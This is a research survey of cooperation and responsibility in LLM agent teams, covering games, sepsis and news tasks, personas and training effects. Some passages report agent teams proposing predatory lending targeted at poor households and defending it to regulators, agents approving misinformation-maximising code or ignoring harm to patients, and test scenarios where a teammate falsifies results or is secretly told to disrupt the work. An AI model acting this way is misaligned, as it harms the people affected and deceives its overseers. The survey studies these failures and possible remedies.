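If agents loafed as people do, signing their work should make them contribute more. Malenfant tested this with 13 open models by comparing signed and unsigned warnings in the two-agent game. Signing lowered the rate of helping by an average of 0.17 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Teams also succeeded slightly less often when the warnings were signed, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

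This is a weak test of identifiability, because an unsigned warning in a two-agent game can only have come from the other agent. Ten of the 13 models also never achieved team success in either version, so many of them may have struggled with the task regardless of the notes. A better test would use a capable model in a larger team and tell each agent beforehand that someone would score its individual work.

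Scoring each agent's contribution is difficult when agents build on one another's work. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the problem as using a record of what the team did to give each agent a score that explains its role in the output. One common approach scores an agent by how the result would have changed without it. But if two agents independently find the same bug, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, avoids this by averaging what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could have joined. In this example, each agent joins first, and so adds the discovery, in one of the two possible orders, which gives each half the credit.

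Asking agents to monitor one another can also reduce a team's output. Heo and colleagues had teams of four GPT-5.4 mini agents make soup in a version of the video game *Overcooked*, sometimes with one agent secretly instructed to disrupt the work. One prompt asked the agents to point out bottlenecks, and a stronger one also asked them to identify who was causing the problem. The stronger prompt helped against the most damaging kind of disruptor, but it reduced the number of soups by 37.5 per cent in teams without a disruptor. A program that logs each agent's actions could identify contributions without interrupting the agents' work, although someone would still have to decide how much each action was worth.

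## Responsibility for the shared result in agent teams

An agent can work hard on its own part of a job and still ignore a fault in the finished product. This differs from social loafing because the agent's own output does not fall. Psychologists study it as diffusion of responsibility, which means being less likely to act on a problem because others who could act are present.

John Darley and Bibb Latané measured the effect in 1968. Students in separate rooms discussed college life over headphones, and one voice, a recording, called for help as if having a seizure. When students believed nobody else could hear the victim, 85 per cent tried to help before the voice fell silent, after 52 seconds on average. When they believed four others could also hear, only 31 per cent did, after 166 seconds on average.

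The victim may not be worse off as a result. If five listeners each independently have a 31 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent. A team of agents that misses a fault that a single agent would have fixed has therefore failed more completely, because none of its members acted.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the seizure experiment with agents built on Llama 3 70B in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*. They used both plain agents and agents with extra modules that made them imagine what might happen next and reflect on themselves and others.

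| Helped the victim, per cent (Dong and colleagues) | No other bystander | One other | Four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85 | 62 | 31 |
| Plain agents | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Agents with all the modules | 92 | 69 | 31 |

The plain agents showed no bystander effect. It appeared only in agents with modules that Dong and colleagues had designed to imitate human psychology. But each agent chose a sequence of six actions from a list, which may have made it easy to include a helpful one. It is also obvious that someone needs help in a medical emergency, whereas a fault in a team's product may go unnoticed unless someone looks for it.

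Other researchers use "bystander effect" and "diffusion of responsibility" in different senses. Shehata and Li call their result a bystander effect, although their models mostly gave up correct answers to agree with others. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines diffusion by who is to blame. If fish die only when two factories both pollute a river, either factory could have prevented the deaths, so both are responsible. The experiments below instead test whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team.

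### One agent against an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. Each team's members shared one goal, unlike the agents in *Worse Together*, which served different users. "Aligned" here means following Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. In 10 of the 12 tasks, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client whose business goal conflicted with those principles. In the other two, a team wrote software.

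One client was a bank that wanted to earn more from consumer lending. Its data showed that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of minority communities. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target them and proposed financial education and fairer loans instead. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and steering them into repeated refinancing, with paperwork to defend the plan to regulators. Shen and colleagues report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that single agents scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while teams scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

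Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal receives a perfect ethics score. But leaving out refusals only reduced the total ethics gap between single agents and teams in the Opus 4.1 experiments from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a 1-to-7 scale. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing their origin also rated the teams' proposals less ethical.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and the agents doing them rarely considered the ethics of the whole project. Agents who did raise concerns often got no reply, and their colleagues then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced program itself. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may lead each agent to assume that someone else is responsible for safety.

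The ethics penalty for working in a team depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a medical software task, but stayed at 0.14 in a news recommendation task. The GPT models showed no consistent penalty, but this doesn't show that their teams are safe, because single GPT-4.1 agents also scored low on ethics and GPT-5 mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format.

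### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026). In their main task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The safety goal is to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases, and the business goal is to spend an average of at most $1,000 per patient.

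No program can meet both goals. The 100 test patients include 28 with sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. The experiment therefore measures which goal the agents sacrifice.

In the single-agent version, one agent received the whole task. In the team version, a project manager divided it into eight modules, one for each of eight coders, all running on the same model. The coders could not message one another, but they could read and edit everything in a shared workspace. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. The table also includes results from a second task, described below.

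| How far teams fell below a single agent on safety, percentage points (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Sepsis classifier | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a gap of 59 points, which means that the team's program missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. But the model had the smallest gap on the news task, so the gap did not consistently grow or shrink with capability.

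To look for diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and record whether anyone in the run had tested the complete program on real data, seen that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Sonnet also recorded whether agents who saw harm said that somebody else should fix it or argued that it did not need fixing. Mythos Preview teams tested the program and discovered harm less often than single agents, and they were less likely to try to fix the harm they discovered.

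Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated the gap between runs that were alike in these respects. Averaged over all five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program reduced the gap to 18.4 points. Also adjusting for whether any agent had discovered harm reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempts to fix the harm reduced it to 3.9. Together, the three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the gap.

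This is good evidence of where the teams failed, but weaker evidence of why. Repairing a program that misses patients is a direct way to raise its score, so we would expect runs with attempted repairs to score higher, as they did. The analysis does not show why agents in teams attempted fewer repairs. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so another factor, such as how well the modules fitted together, could have affected both the repairs and the score. Sonnet 4.6 had each run's final result when it assessed the transcripts, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

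### Weaker evidence from news and consulting

In the second task, agents build a program that recommends 50 of 90 news articles. Half of the articles are misinformation, and these tend to attract more views. The safety goal is to keep misinformation to at most 5 per cent of the recommendations. But only 45 articles are reliable, so any list of 50 contains at least five pieces of misinformation, or 10 per cent.

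Teams again did worse than single agents, but testing, discovery and repair accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant. Agents discovered harm in about 7 per cent of ordinary team runs, compared with 27 per cent on the sepsis task. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Most of the loss on this task must therefore have another cause. One possible cause is a difference in design. In Shen and colleagues' version of the task, single agents usually hard-coded safeguards against misinformation, and teams almost never did.

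The consulting tasks used the ten scenarios from the earlier study, with teams of 11 or 12 agents. Opus 4.1 again showed a clear gap, Opus 4.7 showed some gap, and the other models showed smaller ones. These comparisons exclude runs that produced no proposal, which in the worst case were 124 of 150 single-agent runs. If many of those agents were refusing an unethical request, the results understate how cautious single agents are.

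### Naming someone to check the whole

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. In one, the whole team shared a group chat. In another, each module needed approval from a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager. A stricter version required reviewers to consider the safety of the complete system. The researchers also had the manager either write a document specifying what a safe system must do or name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file.

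| Change in safety score compared with an ordinary team, percentage points (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Sepsis classifier | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

These are averages over the five models. Combining a lead with a document worked most reliably. On the sepsis task, it brought every model's teams into the range between a single agent with the ordinary prompt and a single agent reminded that it was responsible for safety. On the news task, it nearly closed the gap between teams and single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. On the consulting task with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead alone raised teams above the single agent, and adding a document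 raised them further.

The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. With a lead, sepsis teams tested and repaired the program about as often as single agents did. The document hardly changed how often teams tested the program or discovered harm, so it probably made the coders more cautious within their own modules. Both remedies also cost the simulated hospital money, because catching more sepsis cases means treating more patients.

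Review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the whole system. Shen and colleagues had seen reviewers run the existing tests and approve another agent's work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. Group chat helped Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on the sepsis task but did not help consistently across models and tasks.

Naming an agent as leader may not be enough to make it act. When Dong and colleagues did this in their seizure experiment, two-thirds of the leaders in six-person groups only gave orders, while the other third also acted themselves. The lead agent in Srinivasan and colleagues' study had an explicit duty to make the whole system safe and permission to edit other agents' work.

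### Leaving it to others or following instructions

The teams' behaviour may come from their instructions rather than a bystander motive. A coder told to write one module may leave the rest alone because the instructions imply that it should. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this is often sensible, since an agent that changes things outside its task can itself cause harm. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a blog post about a similar experiment, speculates that agents do not like going beyond the job descriptions in their prompts.

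The safety lead's success fits both explanations. Naming one person makes it clear who should act, a standard remedy for the bystander effect, but it also gives one agent a new instruction.

A more informative remedy was a prompt telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should test it and fix any fault, whoever had caused it. If agents had neglected the system only because it was outside their instructions, this prompt should have worked about as well as naming a lead, but it did not reliably close the gap. We would expect that result if each coder left the job to the other seven. But the result could also have practical causes, since a coder that finishes early may have no complete program to test, and eight agents repairing the same files could undo one another's work.

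Among people, diffusion of responsibility grows with the number of bystanders, but the evidence for agent teams is mixed. In Shen and colleagues' software tasks, Opus 4.1 teams of two, four and eight all scored lower on ethics than single agents, with no clear further decline as teams grew. This would be expected if dividing the work lowers scores regardless of team size. Opus 4.5 teams did score lower as they grew, but larger teams also split the task into narrower pieces, which could explain the decline instead.

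*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of models. It scored 18 models only on tasks that each model could solve alone, using the lightest reasoning setting available. In some tasks, the team needed something that was nobody's job. In others, a teammate falsified or hid a result and asked the model to go along with it, or the model took over work in which a weaker model had cheated.

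| Average score, per cent (Wu and colleagues) | Acts on a problem nobody owns | Reports misconduct | Checks and repairs inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87 | 100 | 84 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73 | 100 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 100 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54 | 100 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8 | 85 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5 | 86 | 63 |

Haiku 5.5 usually reported misconduct that a teammate put in front of it but almost never took on a problem that nobody had assigned. That looks more like a lack of initiative than indifference to the team's result. In the last column, the inherited job belongs to the model, yet Opus 5.5 still failed about a third of the time, which is also hard to explain by diffusion of responsibility. But Wu and colleagues did not vary how many others could have acted, so their results cannot establish whether diffusion played a role.

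A direct test would keep the agent's instructions the same and change only who else could act. Suppose a coder has finished its module, and a report in the shared workspace shows that the complete program misses most sepsis cases. In one version of the prompt, the other coders have left and nobody will look at the program again before the hospital uses it. In the other, eight coders with the same access are still at work. If the agent has a bystander motive, it should repair or report the fault less often in the second version. If it is only keeping to its assigned module, it should ignore the fault equally often in both. Repeating both versions with explicit permission to change any file could show how much of the agent's inaction comes from a lack of authority.

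In Malenfant's game, agents pay to look up a danger that threatens a teammate. The game cannot serve as this test in its present form because only one agent can look up each danger, so no agent can rely on another to do it. Letting several agents look up the same danger would bring the game closer, but the lookup would have to be free, because a selfish agent would also prefer to let someone else pay.

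Until someone runs such a test, "diffusion of responsibility" is a better description of what the teams did than an explanation of why they did it. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, so it is unknown whether their remedies would work for teams built on other models.

### When one member works against the team

Every agent in the sepsis teams was cooperative. In a soup-making experiment with GPT-5.4 mini, also from November 2026, Heo and colleagues studied what happens when one member is disruptive. That member misbehaved in about 30 per cent of the relevant steps, and each team had 180 seconds to cook while talking in a shared chat. The researchers ran 720 games, 30 for each combination of three kitchen layouts, four conditions (no disruption or one of three kinds) and the two monitoring prompts.

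One kind of disruptive member agrees to do a job and then does something else, another takes over its teammates' jobs, and the third leaves ingredients in inconvenient places. The table gives results under the milder monitoring prompt. The second-to-last column shows the share of games with a chat message that contained a correction directed at the disruptive member. The last column shows the share in which one such message also described the problem.

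| Disruptive member (Heo and colleagues) | Mean soups made | Action step at which the team first noticed | Correction aimed at the member, per cent | Same message described the problem, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Breaks its word | 6.0 | 47 | 90 | 61 |
| Takes over others' jobs | 6.3 | 42 | 88 | 54 |
| Misplaces ingredients | 4.7 | 77 | 97 | 31 |

Teams nearly always singled out the disruptive member, but this often helped little. The hidden prompt determined that member's behaviour, so the others could recover only by working around it. They did this best when the member broke its promises. In almost half of their corrections in those games, the speaker announced a change to its own plan, such as taking over the neglected job. When ingredients were misplaced, agents repeated the same request without new information in 64 of 90 games, and output hardly recovered.

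Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on naming the member and describing the problem in one message. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because the three kinds of disruption differ in other ways. Misplaced ingredients are harder to trace to a cause, which could make them harder both to describe and to work around.

A program detected stalled work and triggered a message from an agent, whose prompt required it to address a specific teammate. The agent had to work out what was wrong, but it did not have to decide whether to speak, so the high rate of naming is not evidence that agents take responsibility unprompted.

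The stronger prompt, which has agents look for a culprit, raised output from 2.7 to 4.8 soups when ingredients were misplaced and from 5.0 to 6.5 when a member took over others' jobs. It made no significant difference when a member broke its word. It lowered output in teams with no disruptive member because agents treated ordinary delays as a teammate's failure and interrupted one another to complain. The size of these effects is uncertain because the averages quoted above for the milder prompt differ from those in the table, which gives 4.7 soups rather than 2.7 for misplaced ingredients.

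When Heo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B, misplaced ingredients were again the slowest problem to notice and the most damaging. In a small pilot, teams took 118 to 138 steps to notice misplaced ingredients when the disruptive agent handled the chopping or the pots, compared with 72 to 77 when it delivered raw ingredients. Agents at the later stages, chopping and cooking, had instructions to help with deliveries early on, so teammates could mistake their disruption for help.

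## What prompts change

In Heo and colleagues' kitchen task, the disruptive cooks ran on the same model as their teammates and differed only in a hidden instruction. An agent's apparent motives may therefore come from its prompt rather than from the model.

A motive can change with a new goal, persona or relationship to the other players, because each gives the agent a reason to act differently. It should persist when only the currency units, language or layout change, but some models' cooperation in SILICA did not persist when Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the actions.

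### The same dilemma in different units

A particularly clean test is to multiply every payoff in a game by the same positive number. A selfish player should make the same choice as before, because the most profitable move is still the most profitable. An inequity-averse player should too, because the change scales every term of the Fehr–Schmidt formula equally and so leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged.

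*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same model. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told each agent to keep its total penalty low. Each agent received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received 10.

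The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and used prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. With six models and ten repetitions of every combination, this made 12,000 games.

| Cooperation, per cent (Han and colleagues) | Penalties × 0.01 | Original penalties | Penalties × 1,000 | Gap between highest and lowest of the ten scales, points |
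|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 81 | 87 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 58 | 65 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79 | 77 | 68 | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48 | 42 | 41 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 45 | 40 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64 | 64 | 58 | 7 |

The scale of the numbers affected every model's cooperation by more than chance would explain, but not in the same direction. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more when the numbers were larger, while Qwen and both Gemini models cooperated somewhat less. An average over several models hides much of the effect because these changes partly cancel out.

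People also respond to the size of the stakes, but usually modestly, and mainly when the money is large relative to their income. The penalties in this experiment had no real value at any scale. Grok also does not appear to have been responding to rising stakes, because its cooperation fell from 88 per cent when the penalties were multiplied by 10 to 65 per cent at 100, then rose to 87 per cent at 1,000.

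The effect was already present in the first round, when an agent had seen only its instructions, so agents' reactions to each other cannot fully explain it. The size of the numbers seems to matter more than how they were written, at least for Gemini 3.5. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation by about 1 percentage point, while raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 10 points. Han and colleagues do not claim to know the cause of the effect.

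The language of the prompt affected both how often agents cooperated and how they responded to the size of the penalties. With the original penalties, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 86 per cent of rounds in English, 55 per cent in French and 50 per cent in Vietnamese. When the penalties were 100 times smaller, its cooperation fell to 45 per cent in English but rose to 75 per cent in French. Comparisons with Chinese and Arabic are less reliable, because the prompts in those languages described penalties but included an instruction to maximise a reward.

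Changing the language is also a less clean test than changing the scale, because an agent could reasonably expect a partner who speaks another language to behave differently, much as offers in ultimatum games differ between countries. But this expectation would not explain why smaller numbers made the same model less cooperative in English and more cooperative in French.

Every agent in the experiment had a persona, so the results do not show how scale affects a model without one. Scale may have changed how the models interpreted their personas.

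### When "selfish" agents cooperate more

Han and colleagues used one-sentence personas, which in English were "You are cooperative" and "You are selfish." The table shows how much more often agents cooperated when given the cooperative persona than when given the selfish one. Negative numbers mean that agents with the selfish persona cooperated more.

| Effect of the cooperative persona, percentage points (Han and colleagues) | Penalties × 0.01 and 0.1 | Penalties × 0.25 to 1,000 |
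|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +58 | +68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

Qwen cooperated in 7 per cent of rounds when told that it was cooperative and in 80 per cent when told that it was selfish. Its overall rate of about 44 per cent, which barely changed with scale, is an average of these two nearly opposite patterns.

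Han and colleagues think the interrogation story is the most likely reason. A "cooperative" suspect could mean one who helps the police, which in this game means betraying the other suspect. This explanation fits Qwen and Grok, whose personas had the opposite of their intended effect at every scale. It does not explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 switched from one interpretation to the other when the penalties became small. Telling the same story without the word "cooperative", for instance by instructing agents to care about the other suspect's sentence, would test the explanation.

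Personas have more predictable effects when the situation makes it clearer how they should behave. In 2023, Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell found that GPT-3.5 could, to some extent, play the prisoner's dilemma in line with descriptions of altruism or selfishness, but it adapted poorly to its partner's moves.

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of personas with the effect of changing the model or the game. They tested the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024, so their results describe models that are long out of date. In their versions of the trust game, a sender could give up to 12 points and a receiver could return any share of the points it then held. The models played one round, six rounds, or up to six rounds with a die roll that could end the game early.

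Changing the persona had about 2 to 2.5 times as large an effect on the amounts sent and returned as changing the model. The type of game had a smaller effect on sending and almost none on returning. In the single-round game, ChatGPT-4 sent 23 per cent of its points when told to play as a selfish person and 73 per cent when told to play as an unselfish one. Claude sent 20 and 87 per cent respectively.

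These contrasts are much larger than those between real people. Ou and colleagues grouped 82 women from an earlier experiment by how much they had given away in a dictator game. In the single-round trust game, the least generous returned 18 per cent of their points and the most generous 20 per cent. The "selfish" models returned 0 to 17 per cent and the "unselfish" ones 37 to 50 per cent, so they followed the literal meaning of the labels rather than matching how such people behave. The models also played without a persona before they received one, which may have led them to exaggerate the difference.

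Personas did not make play consistent either. Claude with a selfish persona sent 20 per cent in the single-round game, 18 per cent in the version with the die, and 66 per cent at the start of the six-round game. A selfish sender might send more in the six-round game to encourage repayment in later rounds, but later rounds were also likely in the version with the die.

### Telling agents how they are related

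Unlike a persona, which describes one agent, a relationship gives an agent a reason to treat particular others well or badly. In August 2026, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* added such relationships to the GovSim fishing game. The prompt told agents either how favourably they regarded each other, how much they trusted each other's statements, or how they responded to each other's proposals. These descriptions contain no information about the lake, unlike the sentence about safe catches that rescued many earlier GovSim groups.

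The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and scored each group on a combination of measures, such as how long the fish lasted and how often agents overfished. In groups of three, positive relationships clearly produced better scores than negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. The other two, both involving Qwen, were uncertain.

Describing positive relationships in the prompt was not reliably better than describing none. In groups of five, these descriptions made little difference to GPT-4.1, often helped Llama, and had mixed effects on the other two models. The benefit also depended on which pairs of agents the prompt described. Prompting Llama agents to be receptive to each other's proposals raised their score by 41 points when the relationships formed a chain, but by only 0.3 when they formed a tree, even though the agents could talk to everyone in both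 cases.

Telling agents that all relationships were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with groups of three that received no such statement. This may be because these models treat unfamiliar partners as mildly friendly by default, so "neutral" implies a less friendly relationship. The added text also told agents to take the relationships into account, which may have distracted them from the fish.

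Agents may harvest better under positive relationships because they are more concerned for the others, or because they agree more readily. The same researchers tested the second explanation by having three models debate exam questions. A team of Llama, Qwen and Mixtral models reached unanimity after 34 per cent of initial disagreements when they were dismissive of each other's opinions, and after 77 per cent when they were receptive. The share of those unanimous answers that were correct fell from 67 to 58 per cent. Agents that agree this easily will preserve a lake if someone proposes a low catch, whether or not they give any weight to their neighbours' income.

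### Personas fitted to human data

The experiments above start with a chosen persona and measure its effect. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, instead search for the mix of personas that best reproduces human choices. They take candidate personas from a theory of how people decide, fit the mix to one game, and then test it on different games.

Their main example is the 11–20 game, in which a player earns a bonus by asking for exactly one less than the other player. Without a persona, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 per cent of games, while people's requests varied much more. Manning and Horton wrote ten personas, most of which described how many steps ahead an agent thinks. They ran each persona 100 times and calculated which weights would bring the combined answers closest to those of 108 students. Almost half the weight went to a persona described as thinking one to three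 steps ahead, and a third went to one described as varying between zero and five steps.

They measured the remaining mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It fell from 2.7 for plain GPT-4o to 0.3 for the mix. On two variants of the game not used for fitting, the mix reduced the mismatch by 84 and 71 per cent. They then invented four games with numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7 and recruited 955 people to play them. The same mix reduced the mismatch by 53 to 73 per cent.

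Manning and Horton tested personas without a relevant theory, and these failed. When they used historical figures, the fitting procedure gave Julius Caesar 89 per cent of the weight, but nearly all the agents asked for 19, as plain GPT-4o did. No mix of such similar answers can reproduce a varied human distribution. Personas based on personality types failed for the same reason.

A third set of agents had instructions such as "You always pick 17". The right mix of these agents matched the students perfectly, but it gave the same answers when the payoffs changed and people chose differently. In the new games, these agents were still instructed to pick numbers above 10, which the rules did not allow. A persona can produce a new answer for a new game if it describes a way of reasoning, but not if it specifies the answer.

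For a broader test, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games with different ranges, bonuses and rules, drew 1,500 at random, and collected choices from 4,249 people. On average, the mix gave people's choices 1.54 times the probability that plain GPT-4o did. It also beat the Nash equilibrium and a standard model of limited reasoning. But it gave people's choices only 1.22 times the probability they would have if every number were equally likely. The other three methods must therefore have done worse than a uniform guess, so beating them is less impressive.

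These games test strategic reasoning, so they show that a theory-based prompt can carry over to new situations, but not that a prompted social motive will. Manning and Horton do report substantially lower error in games about dividing money, using prompts with numerical traits that they adjusted to fit human choices. Adjusting those traits is closer to fitting the weights in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, but predicting people's choices well would not mean that GPT-4o shares their preferences.

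### Whose motive is it?

A prompted motive comes from the prompt, since the instruction doesn't change the model and the tendency disappears without it. Abels and colleagues' models, for instance, showed an aversion to inequality only when told to have one. The beliefs that Yadav and colleagues assigned to their bargainers mattered more than theory-of-mind prompts did.

The model has to interpret what "selfish" or "cooperative" means in a particular game, and Han and colleagues found that models' interpretations can differ completely.

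A motive that comes from a prompt can still be the agent's motive, because an agent is a model together with its role and instructions. A lawyer's loyalty to a client also comes with the job, and it is no less reliable for that. The test is whether the model and prompt together behave consistently when irrelevant details change. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite comes closest to passing, since the cooperative persona made it more cooperative at all ten scales. Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same persona fails, because dividing the penalties by ten reversed the persona's effect.

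## What training changes

Unlike a prompt, training changes the model itself. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, including stories about generosity and textbooks on game theory. Instruction tuning then teaches it to answer requests in ways that people prefer. For reasoning models, developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model works through problems at length and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers or customers can also fine-tune a finished model on examples of the behavior they want.

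More than one training stage can affect cooperation. In Teo's experiments, instruction-tuned models gave more in the first round than models that had only been pretrained. *Coopshift* (2026) compares versions of the same models saved after different stages and finds that the later stages amplify a "memory curse", in which agents cooperate less when they see more of the past.

### Similar skill, different cooperation

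Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so behaviour that comes mainly from pretraining should be similar across companies. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining games and social dilemmas, and found this similarity in strategic skill but not in cooperation. Coordination scores all fell between 0.62 and 0.85, but cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

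People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. That figure is only a rough guide here, because most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, so players could reward and punish each other.

Cooperation also changed greatly between versions, and in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google.

| Cooperation, per cent (Affonso) | Oldest version | Middle version | Newest version |
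|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | 50.3 (GPT-4o) | 38.5 (GPT-4.1) | 6.3 (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI's Nano models | – | 15.1 (GPT-4.1) | 1.5 (GPT-5) |
| Google's Gemini Flash models | 8.3 (2.0) | 28.5 (2.5) | 56.8 (3) |

The decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models did not extend to the larger GPT-5.4, which cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's four larger models each cooperated between 69 and 71.5 per cent of the time.

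Some of these gaps may come from the opponents. The nine largest models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against fixed programs, and only once in each combination, while the smaller ones also played against each other. Opus 4.6 mostly reciprocated. It cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected, so its average depends heavily on its partners. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated, so more cooperative partners would hardly have raised its average. The models in the table all faced the same mix of opponents.

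Affonso concludes that cooperation comes mainly from each company's training methods, because which company made a model predicted cooperation better than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since companies also choose their own pretraining text and the study did not vary anyone's training. The company is also a poor guide to how its next model will behave, since GPT-4o Mini cooperated half the time and GPT-5 Mini almost never did.

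### Reasoning models and free-riding

Two studies from 2025 suggested that training models to reason makes them selfish. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a one-shot, four-player public goods game. Each player gave all its points or none, and every point given returned half a point to each player.

| Cooperated, out of 100 trials (Li and Shirado) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
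|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

The two models in each of the first three pairs had been trained differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a single model with a reasoning mode that users can turn on, and doing so barely changed its behaviour.

Li and Shirado also tested the effect of reasoning within a single model, GPT-4o, by prompting it to work in steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell to 33 per cent, and asking it to reconsider its first answer more than halved the rate. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the published example the last one was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The steps may therefore have lowered cooperation by giving the model a selfish goal.

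In ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. After the two models played together, GPT-4o cooperated less and o1 cooperated more.

In the other 2025 study, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. They began each round by choosing between two groups, only one of which allowed rewards and punishments. Members of that group could spend up to 20 extra tokens on them. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from another member.

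| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Mean contribution out of 20 tokens | Chose the group with rewards and punishments, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| People, from an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93 (final rounds) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70 |

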